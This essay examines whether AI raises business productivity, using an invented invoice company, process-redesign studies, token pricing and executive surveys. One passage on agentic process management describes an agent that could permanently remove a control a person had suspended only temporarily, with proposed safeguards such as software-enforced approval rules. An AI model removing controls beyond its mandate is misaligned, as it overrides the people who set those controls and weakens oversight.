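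Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright credit cheaper electricity and changes in the labor market as well as the new layouts. Until electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, replacing a factory that still worked was seldom profitable. The end of mass immigration from Europe also pushed up wages, and employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer.

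Newer research challenges the idea that gains had to come slowly. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effects of electricity between 1890 and 1940, using differences in industries' energy needs and in counties' distance from early hydroelectric plants, and found rapid and lasting gains in labour productivity. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron) compared individual manufacturers in North Carolina and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

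These results fit the claim that reorganisation matters, since Fiszbein and colleagues also found that organisational changes quickly followed electrification and may have contributed to the gains. But the long national delay may mostly reflect how late factories adopted electricity, so it is a weak justification for an AI project that still hasn't produced gains after several years.

### Why productivity can fall first

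Even a good redesign can make productivity look worse at first. The company pays people to map the process, clean up supplier records, test the software and train staff, while output stays the same. Later it needs less labour for each invoice. Measured productivity therefore dips before rising above its old level, a pattern called the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose the invented company already uses the model with one check, at 1,113 staff hours a month, and spends 400 more hours a month for six months on the redesign.

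| Period | Staff hours per month | Invoices per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 1,113 | 9.0 |
| During the six months of work | 1,513 | 6.6 |
| After the redesign | 682 | 14.7 |

Someone reviewing the project after five months would see a 26% fall in productivity. The redesign takes 2,400 hours and saves 431 hours a month once finished, so the company breaks even near the end of the first year.

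Both the dip and the later rise are partly accounting effects, because nobody counts the better process as output while staff develop it during the six months, or as an input when they use it afterwards. Spreading the 2,400 hours over three years would add 67 hours a month and lower the final figure from 14.7 to 13.4 invoices an hour.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and Kroff (2025) applied the idea to US Census Bureau data on AI in industry and concluded that adoption doesn't guarantee short-run gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found a productivity paradox, which they think probably reflects delayed revenue. But most of the companies had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions, and the typical company had invested little in new capital.

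A company that has only bought AI subscriptions has no reason to expect the later rise in productivity, because it hasn't done the reorganisation that would produce it. Managers can also use the J-curve to excuse any failure, since a useless project looks the same in its first months as a good one. Before starting, the company should write down when it expects to break even and what result would make it stop.

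### Finding possible changes in a log

An *event log* records which step happened in each case, when, and who did it. Consultants have long searched these logs by hand for steps to change. Sai, Winter and Dijkman (2026) automated much of this search in *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign*. They judged that 16 of the 29 standard heuristics could be both detected and applied automatically, and they built rules for seven. They considered outsourcing unsuitable, for example, because a log contains nothing about outside suppliers.

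In one of their logs, the software proposes eliminating a step if more than half of cases skip it, cases wait for it more than 66 times as long as the work takes, and the work takes under 0.27 hours. Such a step could be pointless, or it could be a legal check that applies to few cases. A language model, GPT-5.5, therefore considers the step's name and its place in the process before accepting or rejecting the proposal. The model then chooses between conflicting proposals, such as deleting a step and moving it, and ordinary software edits the process diagram.

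The rules found 12 of the 14 real opportunities in 17 small artificial processes, but also made 22 false proposals. The model kept all 12 good proposals and rejected 10 of the false ones. The final plans contained 10 good changes and 11 bad ones, which is too many bad changes to apply the plans without review. However, the test was hard for the model because the steps had single letters for names.

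Sai and colleagues then simulated redesigns of two real processes for handling loan applications, running each version 20 times.

| Log | Mean time per case before | Mean time per case after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.5 hours | 5.0 hours | −8.7% |
| 2017 | 24.0 hours | 9.2 hours | −61.5% |

Most of the 61.5% comes from having staff handle applications one at a time at two steps where they had worked in batches. The simulation originally had no waits for batches, so the researchers added one before each of these two steps, equal to the average interval between batches. The redesign removed these waits. The added waits may have been too long, because if batches are evenly spaced, an application that arrives at a random time waits only half the interval on average.

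A simulation also assumes that staff and customers behave as before. In the 2017 process, the simulated staff were busy only about 17% of the time, so they could usually deal with a case when it arrived. Real staff may handle cases in batches because they have other duties. In the 2012 process, the redesign removed a step in which staff phoned customers about their loan offers. The simulation counts the time saved but not the loans the bank might lose without the calls. Sai and colleagues left quality out of the simulation and say experts should review the proposals before anyone applies them.

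Models can also help an analyst work through a process diagram. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization*, Kumar, Zhao and Dobariya (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, now an old model, a diagram of a mortgage process with deliberate mistakes. It found the mistakes and correctly calculated the time and cost of six possible changes. It also flagged that many lenders require signed disclosures before they fix the interest rate, although the diagram showed the two steps in parallel. An analyst might not find that rule in a log or a simulation. But o3 also counted skipping a vice-president's approval as a time saving, because the researchers had listed it as an option, and this does not show that the lender could safely skip it.

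### Agents that run the process

Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) expect only modest gains from putting agents into existing steps, because companies gained most from earlier technologies after redesigning the work. Their paper, *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, proposes using agents to manage whole processes and improve them continuously. The system would monitor running cases, predict delays, choose the next action and eventually find, test and apply improvements itself. It would also route work by difficulty, with agents answering simple customer enquiries, rule-based software processing billing disputes that follow fixed steps, and people handling sensitive complaints.

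Calvanese and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could change a process. In *adaptation*, it departs from the usual steps for one case, perhaps by accepting a supplier's signed delivery note while the receipt system is down. In *evolution*, it changes the process for all later cases. If the agent learned from several such outages that delivery notes are good enough, it could permanently remove a control that someone had suspended only temporarily.

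Their answer is to limit the agent's autonomy with a *frame*. A frame could forbid paying a supplier with new bank details until a person confirms them, but let the agent decide how to get the confirmation. Calvanese and colleagues also describe purchasing software that enforces a two-person approval rule. This is safer than putting the rule in the agent's instructions, which the agent could misread. Both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether a company run this way would do better.

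### Does redesign cause the gains?

Consultancies often report that the companies with the best results from AI redesigned more of their work, but this doesn't show that redesign caused the results. Well-managed, profitable companies can better afford a redesign and might have done well anyway, and executives may be more inclined to call a project a redesign after it has succeeded.

The measures of success are also weak. The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers* summarises several surveys. In McKinsey's, from November 2025, 39% of companies reported that AI had raised operating profit, mostly by less than 5%. In a survey by the Wharton School and a consultancy, 74% reported a positive return on generative AI, but one of its researchers said it was best understood as reflecting the "vibe".

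The best available test is a randomised experiment with 515 young companies in a three-month startup programme, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). All the companies received access to leading models, credits to use them, and technical training. A random 255 also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the other 260 attended workshops on general business methods. According to Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the examples in the AI workshops included FazeShift, which automated an eight-step process for collecting customer payments and left people to handle only the exceptions.

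| Outcome | Effect of the AI workshops |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | +44% (8.8 instead of 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Chance of having paying customers | +18% (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital the founders wanted | −39.5% |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Because both groups had the same tools and technical training, the difference must come from the workshops. This is strong evidence that knowing where to use AI can matter as much as having it, but weaker evidence that redesign itself helps. The researchers randomised information about reorganisation, and a company could respond by finding more uses for AI without reorganising its work. The examples also contained ordinary business advice, such as selling a service by hand before automating it.

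In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. With 2.7 more uses per company, that compounds to about 1.9 times the revenue, so the estimate attributes the whole revenue gain to the extra uses. If the workshops also improved founders' strategy, 26% is too high.

The revenue result depends heavily on the most successful companies, since the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the beginning. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup whose revenue went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week study. The median team had four people, who could change their work in an afternoon. A company with 12 clerks, old accounting software and auditors would find changing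 its process harder.

Another experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well on product development problems as two-person teams without it. This suggests AI can let a company change who does a step, but it doesn't show whether people working alone would still produce good products after a year without colleagues to challenge them.

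Executives' accounts from late 2026 suggest that few large companies have made much progress with redesign. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports on a dinner where one personnel executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what it had bought. Others at the dinner thought whole workflows might need redesigning. Some banks are holding back because they fear hacks, or liability if an agent buys something a customer didn't want. One consultancy chief said almost every company needs a substantial transformation, but also that this was bringing his firm more business.

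None of this evidence separates the benefit of redesign from the benefit of combining it with AI. In the invoice example, the model alone saves 5.32 minutes per invoice and better ordering alone saves 1.00. Combining both with direct payment of clean invoices saves 7.91 minutes. The additional 1.59 minutes come from direct payment, which is possible in this example only because the model has turned the invoices into data. The startup experiment can't show whether redesign helps more with AI than without it, because every company in it had AI.

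The invented company could measure it by randomly assigning its suppliers to four groups: the old process, the model alone, the redesign alone, and both. It should assign suppliers rather than invoices because the redesign starts with the order, and buyers can't easily follow two sets of rules for the same supplier. To keep a few large suppliers from dominating the result, the company should match suppliers of similar size before splitting them between the groups. It should also record urgent deliveries that the warehouse turned away, since waiting a week for a missing part could cost more than the clerks' time.

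## Costing a completed case

A process can save staff time and still lose money, because the company also pays for the model, for people to check it and for the software that connects it to the accounts. To see whether it comes out ahead, the company needs the cost of each case that it completes correctly:

cost per correct case = (model calls + checking + correction + escaped errors + share of fixed costs) ÷ cases completed correctly

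The cost of model calls includes retries and failed attempts. Checking is the time people spend reviewing output, right or wrong, and correction is the time they spend redoing what is wrong. Escaped errors are errors that reviewers miss. Fixed costs, such as integration, licences, maintenance and training, stay much the same whether the company handles 5,000 cases or 10,000. The total also includes the time people spend on any steps still done by hand.

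Escaped errors are easy to count twice. If the company later finds and fixes a wrong invoice, it should add the cost of fixing it to the total and count the invoice as correct.

Finance chief Sarah Friar recommends a similar calculation in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), although her list of costs omits integration and undetected errors. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) notes that OpenAI has an incentive to move attention away from token prices, since its models are among the most expensive. The measure is still sound, and it doesn't always favour expensive models. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them.

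### Cost of pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a narrower figure, the expected money cost of getting one correct solution from a model:

cost of pass = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt is correct

If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 90.25% of the time, the cost of pass is about $0.11. A model that costs $0.02 per attempt but succeeds only 15% of the time has a higher cost of pass, about $0.13. If a model never succeeds, its cost of pass is infinite, so Erol and colleagues also include the cost of hiring a human expert and take the cheapest option for each problem.

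The formula assumes that attempts are independent and continue until one is correct. Neither is likely with invoices. Suppose the 90.25% is an average over 10,000 invoices, of which the model always gets 9,025 right and always gets the other 975, all blurred scans, wrong. Retrying the blurred scans would then cost money without ever producing a correct result. Running the model several times on the same invoices would reveal this pattern, which can't be seen from the average success rate alone.

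Someone also has to decide when an agent's work is done. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't tell when its answer is wrong, so it may stop at a wrong one. In one of the paper's tests, a small model finished all 30 tasks but got none of them right.

In office work, paying someone to spot a failed attempt usually costs more than the attempt itself. A one-minute check at $40 an hour costs $0.67, nearly seven times as much as the model call. When the model fails on a blurred scan, the company pays for the call, the check and seven minutes of manual work, a total of $5.43. Giving the scan straight to a clerk would have cost $4.67.

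### The monthly invoice budget

Using the model with a single final check frees 886 staff hours a month at the invented company. Those hours are worth at most about $35,450. Suppose the company puts half of them to use.

Suppose also that connecting the model to the accounting system costs $180,000, which the company spreads over three years at $5,000 a month. Licences cost another $4,000 a month, maintenance and monitoring $4,000, and training $2,000.

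| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Freed hours put to use | $17,725 |
| Model calls, at $0.10 an invoice | −$1,000 |
| Fixed costs | −$15,000 |
| Net gain | $1,725 |

The cost of a completed invoice falls only from $8.00 to $7.83. The $7.83 includes $1.77 for freed time that the company still pays for but doesn't use.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption | Net gain per month |
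|---|---|
| As above | $1,725 |
| The company uses all the freed hours | $19,450 |
| The company uses a quarter of the freed hours | −$7,138 |
| Model calls cost nothing | $2,725 |
| Model calls cost twice as much | $725 |
| The final check takes two minutes instead of one | −$1,608 |
| The model is 90% accurate at each step instead of 95% | −$433 |
| The company has to rebuild the integration after one year | −$8,275 |

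The share of freed hours that the company uses affects the result most. A 10% change in that share, such as from 50% to 55%, changes the result by about $1,770. A 10% change in fixed costs changes it by $1,500, and a 10% change in the price of model calls changes it by only $100. The company breaks even when it uses 45% of the freed hours. It can find most of its costs in contracts and payroll records, but the share of hours used depends on what managers do after the rollout.

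The cost per invoice also depends on volume, because the fixed costs come to $1.50 an invoice at 10,000 invoices a month and $3.00 at 5,000. If the company puts half the freed hours to use, it needs about 9,000 invoices a month to break even.

### When an error gets through

The budget assumes that clerks catch every error. If they catch only 80%, they let through 195 wrong invoices a month. The apparent saving of 909 hours then raises the net gain to $2,180 before the cost of those errors is counted. An average cost of about $11 per missed error would wipe out that gain. If a specialist spends 15 minutes sorting out each one, the errors cost $1,950 and the gain falls to $230.

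If the company also pays $5,000 to the wrong supplier once a year and never recovers it, the average cost is $417 a month, which turns the $230 gain into a $187 loss. The company handles 120,000 invoices a year, so a trial on 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including such a payment. Records of past wrong payments are a better guide to the possible loss, and having a person approve large payments would limit it.

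Some errors also carry legal costs. Pal and Bhattacharya cite Air Canada, which was liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

Only the increase in errors over the old process counts as a cost of the model. If clerks working by hand let 50 wrong invoices through each month and 195 now get through, the model has added 145.

### What the model calls cost

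Suppose the model takes in 15,000 tokens for each invoice, including the order, receipt and instructions, and produces 2,000. The table uses late-2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $2,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $2,000 |
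| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $1,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $25 |

Invoices can usually wait, which makes them cheaper to process. OpenAI takes 40% off both GPT-6.2 models for eligible background requests with an eight-hour completion window. It charges 10% more if a customer needs the data to stay in a particular region.

An agent can cost far more, because it normally sends its whole history to the model with every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 20 steps use 210,000 input tokens and 40 steps use 820,000. Providers reduce this cost by *caching*, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. On Claude Opus 5.5, reused text costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $4. Caching would cut the input cost of the 20 steps from $0.84 to about $0.14. But Anthropic stores the text for only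 five minutes or an hour after its last use, so if an agent waits a day for a supplier's reply, the business has to pay to process its history again.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how many tokens eight models from 2025 used when fixing real software faults. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. When an agent worked on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and could use up to thirty times as many.

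The expensive runs weren't reliably more accurate. In many of them, the agent kept reopening and editing the same files. A company could therefore cap spending on each case and hand any case that reaches the cap to a person, probably without losing many correct results.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3, a newer model, 2,700 times on five software tasks. The average run cost $0.117 at the lowest reasoning setting and $0.561 at the highest. Replacing a full task description with a short account of the user's problem raised the cost by 29.7%, with no measurable effect on the success rate. If the invoice agent cost $0.561 per case, the company's $1,725 gain would become a loss of $2,885.

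The two studies differ on which tokens cost most. Bai and colleagues found that input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache at a low price. A company can check its own bill before deciding whether to shorten its documents or reduce the number of steps.

Asking an agent to estimate the cost of a task doesn't work well. The models Bai and colleagues tested consistently underestimated their own use. Smékal got better forecasts by running a new task once, for about 11 cents, and combining the result with cost patterns from other tasks. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. The forecast had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90% of settings, so a budget of about twice the estimate would be sensible.

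### Why the cheapest tokens may not be the cheapest option

The cost of a completed case depends on the number of tokens it uses as well as the price per token, and models differ in how much text a token covers. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, 20% less than Claude Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so reading the same invoice costs about 4% more with Opus 5.5. The exact difference depends on the text.

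A model with a higher price per token can also finish a task with fewer tokens. OpenAI's list price per token is two and a half times as high for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Astra cost about the same as Sol on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher.

Staff time can outweigh both differences. In the invoice example, replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 would save $975 a month in model calls. But each additional 1% of invoices that fail adds almost 12 hours of corrections by clerks, worth $467. The saving would disappear if the share of correct invoices fell from 90% to just under 88%. If half of the time freed for clerks went unused, the cheaper model could be about four percentage points worse before it cost more overall. A company can measure the difference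 in accuracy by running both models on a few thousand old invoices with known answers.

### Larger bills than expected

Many companies' AI bills rose in 2026 even as token prices fell. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying significantly more than they had expected. *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 89% of organisations surveyed by Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. Cloudera sells data and AI software, and a "redesign" could be as small as switching models, so the 89% doesn't mean that nearly all companies scaled back.

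SmarterX quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some large companies used up their annual AI budgets in three months. Axios mentions an executive whose company accidentally ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in one month.

The way companies pay is part of the problem. PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* explains that annual licences and prices per employee gave finance departments a predictable cost, whereas token charges rise with use. In May 2026, Microsoft began cancelling most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about six months after opening it to thousands of employees. It moved engineers to its own GitHub Copilot, so cost may not have been the only reason.

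Uber's use of tokens grew much faster than their price fell, but the larger bill could still have been a good investment if the additional work was valuable enough. Finance departments need to calculate the cost per completed case, which requires a record of which process made each model call.

### How a small gain becomes a large claim

Return-on-investment claims often leave out costs or count savings that don't exist. In the next table, each row adds one mistake to those above it.

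| Calculation | Claimed gain per month |
|---|---|
| Full budget, with half the freed hours in use | $1,725 |
| Count all the freed hours | $19,450 |
| Leave out fixed costs | $34,450 |
| Leave out the time for checking and correction | $45,667 |
| Credit the model with savings from better ordering | $52,333 |

The last figure is about 30 times the first, although the model and its accuracy are the same in every row.

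The final mistake is comparing the new system with a badly run process. Better ordering saves the company 167 hours a month without any AI. If the company makes that change when it introduces the model, comparing the result with the old process attributes both savings to the model. A fairer baseline is the old process with any cheap improvements the company could have made anyway.

The baseline should also include the AI tools that staff already have. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model, GLM 5.2, on 220 professional tasks. The paper valued each result at an expert's time multiplied by the occupation's median wage if an AI judge considered it at least as good as the expert's, and at zero otherwise. The average value was $72.27 per task after subtracting the computing costs of all attempts.

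They then compared the same results with work by experts who had used AI themselves. Those experts needed about 23% less time, and the model matched their work only about half as often. Its net value fell by 70%, to about $22 per task. A company whose staff already use an assistant would therefore greatly overestimate an agent's benefit by comparing it with unaided work.

Even the $22 leaves out the cost of human review. The researchers could use an AI judge to sort good results from bad, but it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. The model saved an average of 1.64 hours per task compared with unaided experts. Half an hour of human review per task would use up almost a third of that.

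## Checking company results and national statistics

A company that uses AI to process invoices can calculate its gain on each one. Showing that AI has raised productivity across thousands of companies, or in a whole country, requires other evidence, such as surveys of executives, company accounts, government registers and national statistics. Most of this evidence points to small average gains so far, though with each kind, researchers can miss real gains or attribute gains to AI that have other causes.

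### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69% of companies used AI. The survey counted robotics, image processing and autonomous vehicles as AI, so this isn't the share using generative models. Only 41% used language models to produce text, and a company counted as a user whether one manager drafted e-mails with a model or a whole department depended on it. Adoption figures also vary widely between surveys. A US Census Bureau survey put adoption at 18% of businesses in December 2025, while McKinsey reported 88% of organisations for the same year.

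The survey then asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Executives could choose no effect, or a change in either direction of less than 5% or more than 5%. The researchers counted the smaller changes as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%. Most executives (89%) reported no effect, and the average gain across all of them was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. The average among the 11% who reported an effect was therefore about 2.6%, so most of them probably chose the smaller increase.

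The same executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Americans expected 2.3%, Britons 1.9%, and Germans and Australians 0.9%. The average is weighted by the number of responses from each country, and about 2,500 came from Germany. Weighting by workforce size instead would raise it to roughly 1.9%, because well over half of the workers are in the US.

Executives in the US and UK surveys have been decent but imprecise forecasters of their companies' sales growth. When one company expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's, the actual difference a year later averaged about five points. The effect of AI is harder to forecast than sales, and harder to check afterwards, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without it.

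Sales per employee is also an insensitive measure of office automation. Suppose the invented invoice company has 1,000 employees and the model frees 886 hours a month, the work of about five clerks. If sales stay the same, cutting five jobs raises sales per employee by 0.5%, and keeping the clerks leaves the figure unchanged. An executive could honestly report no effect in either case, so the 89% is compatible with many successful automations in single departments, but it is much harder to reconcile with large gains across whole companies.

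### Why another survey found larger gains

Baslandze and colleagues report larger gains over a shorter period in the May 2026 version of *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The 734 US finance executives they surveyed around the end of 2025 said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in the previous 12 months.

The researchers also calculated a second figure from the same executives' answers about revenue and staff:

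implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If an executive thought AI had raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.5%, the implied gain would be 1.5%. The average implied gain in 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the gain executives reported directly.

| | Four-country survey | US finance executives |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Past three years | Past 12 months |
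| Measure | Sales per employee | Output per worker, or revenue and employment |
| Smallest increase on offer | Less than 5%, counted as 2.5% | 1% to 5%, counted as 3% |
| Largest increase on offer | More than 5%, counted as 7.5% | More than 10%, counted as 15% |
| Average gain | 0.29% | 1.8% reported, 0.6% implied |

The two surveys agree better than their averages suggest, because both found that most companies had seen no change in revenue per worker. According to Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026), the median company had no gain in 2025 on either measure. On the implied measure, which is closer to sales per employee, between a tenth and a quarter of companies gained. In the four-country survey, 11% of companies reported any effect.

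The wording explains much of the difference between 1.8% and the lower figures. Executives asked about "sales per employee" would look to the accounts, but "output per worker" also covers a report that took half as long to write and brought in no money. The finance executives had also just answered questions about their AI spending and their reasons for it, including improving labour productivity, and this may have brought gains to mind.

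The answer categories matter because a few large gains can move an average. If 2% of companies gained more than 10%, they would add 0.30 percentage points to the average in the US survey but only 0.15 in the other. The difference in period, however, makes the results harder to reconcile, because the gain over three years should be at least as large as the gain in the final year alone.

Weighting companies by their number of workers can also change the average a lot. Suppose one company with 1,000 workers gains 3%, and nine companies with 50 workers each gain nothing. The unweighted average gain is 0.3%, but the weighted average is about 2.1%. Weighting isn't the explanation for 2025, though, because the implied gain is 0.6% with or without weights.

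Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap to delayed revenue. In all four broad sectors, the gains reported for 2025 were close to the implied gains expected for 2026. But the same people supplied both numbers, so the match shows only that they expected revenue to follow. People can also misjudge their own speed, as in METR's first trial. Even the implied figure comes from people's opinions rather than company accounts.

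Companies that invested in AI mainly to improve products or reach customers had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025, while those that invested to make production more efficient had no detectable advantage. Automating processes may bring less benefit, but the measure is biased against it. Better products raise revenue, whereas cheaper invoice processing counts as a gain only if the company employs fewer people, because it leaves revenue unchanged.

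### Do companies become more productive after adopting AI?

Company accounts and official statistics don't rely on executives' opinions, but researchers still have to separate the effect of AI from other factors. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, published by the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, October 2026) found a positive and statistically significant relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe. Of the technologies studied, image recognition and AI-based process automation had the most significant links to productivity.

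The paper uses *fixed-effects regression*, which removes differences between companies that stay the same over time. Suppose company A produces $100 of output per hour and adopts AI, while company B produces $80 and doesn't. In a simple comparison, AI would appear to give A a 25% advantage. If A then rises to $104 and B to $82, a fixed-effects comparison uses only the changes, 4% and 2.5%, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 percentage points. This method is much better, but its estimate is still wrong if A was already growing by 4% a year before it adopted AI.

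Yotzov and colleagues found that British companies were more likely to use AI if they were larger, paid better, were more productive, or had faster productivity growth in 2025. AI may have caused some of that growth, but a growing company also has more money to spend on AI and more work to automate. In addition, a company usually needs clean digital records before it can automate a process, and those records would make its staff faster even without automation. The Eurochambres result is encouraging, but it isn't a reliable way for a company to predict its own gain.

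Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to separate the effect of AI from that of good management, using data on more than 12,000 companies in the EU and US. They predicted each European company's AI adoption from the adoption rate of similar American companies. A European company can't influence how many American companies use AI, so the quality of its management should no longer distort the estimate. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs.

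The method works only if American adoption is related to European productivity solely through European adoption. This may not hold if the kinds of company that use AI most in America are also doing well in Europe for another reason, such as rising demand for digital services. The researchers also attribute the gain to *capital deepening*, meaning more equipment and software per worker. That capital costs money, so a 4% rise in labour productivity may involve a much smaller rise in total factor productivity, or none.

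The 4% estimate is also far above what executives report. If 69% of companies use AI and each gained 4%, the average gain would be 2.8%, almost ten times the 0.29% in the four-country survey. The studies cover different companies and years, but a gap this wide suggests that either executives are overlooking gains or the 4% still includes the effect of some other advantage that AI users have.

Danish government registers, which record what people earn and where they work, allow a different kind of check. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), whose result Yotzov and colleagues summarise, estimated that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024, for individual workers or whole workplaces. This is good evidence against large early effects on jobs and pay, but weaker evidence about productivity, since a workplace can produce more with the same people at the same wages. Danish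 users reported saving only about 2.8% of their working hours that year, so wages would have risen only modestly even if employers had passed on the whole saving. The data also predate most of the agents that companies now use.

### What companies tell investors

Executives sound more confident when they talk to shareholders. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) searched transcripts of nearly 500,000 earnings calls from 2000 to 2025 for words related to productivity, and used a small language model to judge whether each sentence was about AI. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 15.6% of sentences about productivity concerned AI, up from 1.5% three years earlier, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

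About 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity referred to future gains. If that share also held in the last quarter of 2025, fewer than 1% of all sentences about productivity described a gain from AI that had already happened. Earnings calls are always partly advertising, and 74% of the other productivity sentences also referred to the future. Still, the higher share for AI suggests that companies had unusually few results from it to report. A useful first check on such a claim is whether it describes a gain that has already happened.

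### From one task to a whole economy

Economists can also start with savings on individual tasks and scale them up. A rule known as Hulten's theorem gives a simple approximation for small changes:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × saving on those tasks × labour's share of cost

Each task counts in proportion to its share of labour cost, so an hour of a lawyer's work counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. Suppose AI could help with 20% of tasks, but over ten years companies find it worthwhile for only a quarter of those, or 5% of all tasks. If AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 25%, and labour makes up 60% of all costs, the gain is 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.75% over the decade. Economists disagree mostly about the first two numbers.

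| Share of tasks affected | Saving on those tasks | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 9.6% |

Yotzov and colleagues compare several published estimates. Acemoglu (2025) puts the gain in US total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani (2023), of Goldman Sachs, estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16%.

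The second estimate is 24 times as large as the first, partly because it measures labour productivity rather than total factor productivity. When companies become more productive, they also tend to invest more, which raises labour productivity further. In a standard growth model, the long-run gain in labour productivity equals the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. With a share of 60%, Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes 1.1%, and the second estimate is then about 15 times as large. For this calculation to give 16%, AI would have to save 40% of the labour cost on 40% of all tasks, as in the last row of the table.

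Estimated productivity gains from AI vary across Europe. *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) predicts a gain of around 1% over five years for 31 countries. That gain would be more than 30% smaller if regulation halved the AI exposure of the tasks, occupations and sectors it covers. The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025) estimates a gain of as much as 5% for Norway in the most optimistic scenario and just below 2% for Romania. Richer countries stand to gain more because they have more office work and their higher wages make saving labour more worthwhile.

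In the invoice example, whether the model makes money for the company depends partly on wages. The model costs $16,000 a month, including fixed costs, and frees 886 hours, so each freed hour costs about $18. A company that pays its clerks $40 an hour can make money on that if it uses enough of the freed time, but one that pays $10 can't, even if the model works equally well and the company uses every hour.

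All these estimates may be too high, because the formula assumes that saved labour produces something else. If companies use only half of the freed hours productively, as in the invoice budget, the 0.75% falls to about 0.38%. The estimates may also be too low, because the formula leaves out new products and faster research and depends on a forecast of which tasks AI will be able to do. Such forecasts quickly become outdated, as the jump in Remote Labor Index scores shows. I trust the low estimates as descriptions of simple cost savings from the tools of 2023 and 2024, but not as limits on what current models could do.

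### What the national figures show

US labour productivity rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The quarterly figures vary much more. The bureau's annualised rate for the third quarter was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the first estimate for the second quarter was 1.4%. An annualised rate shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's growth continued for a year, so productivity rose by about 0.9% in the third quarter itself.

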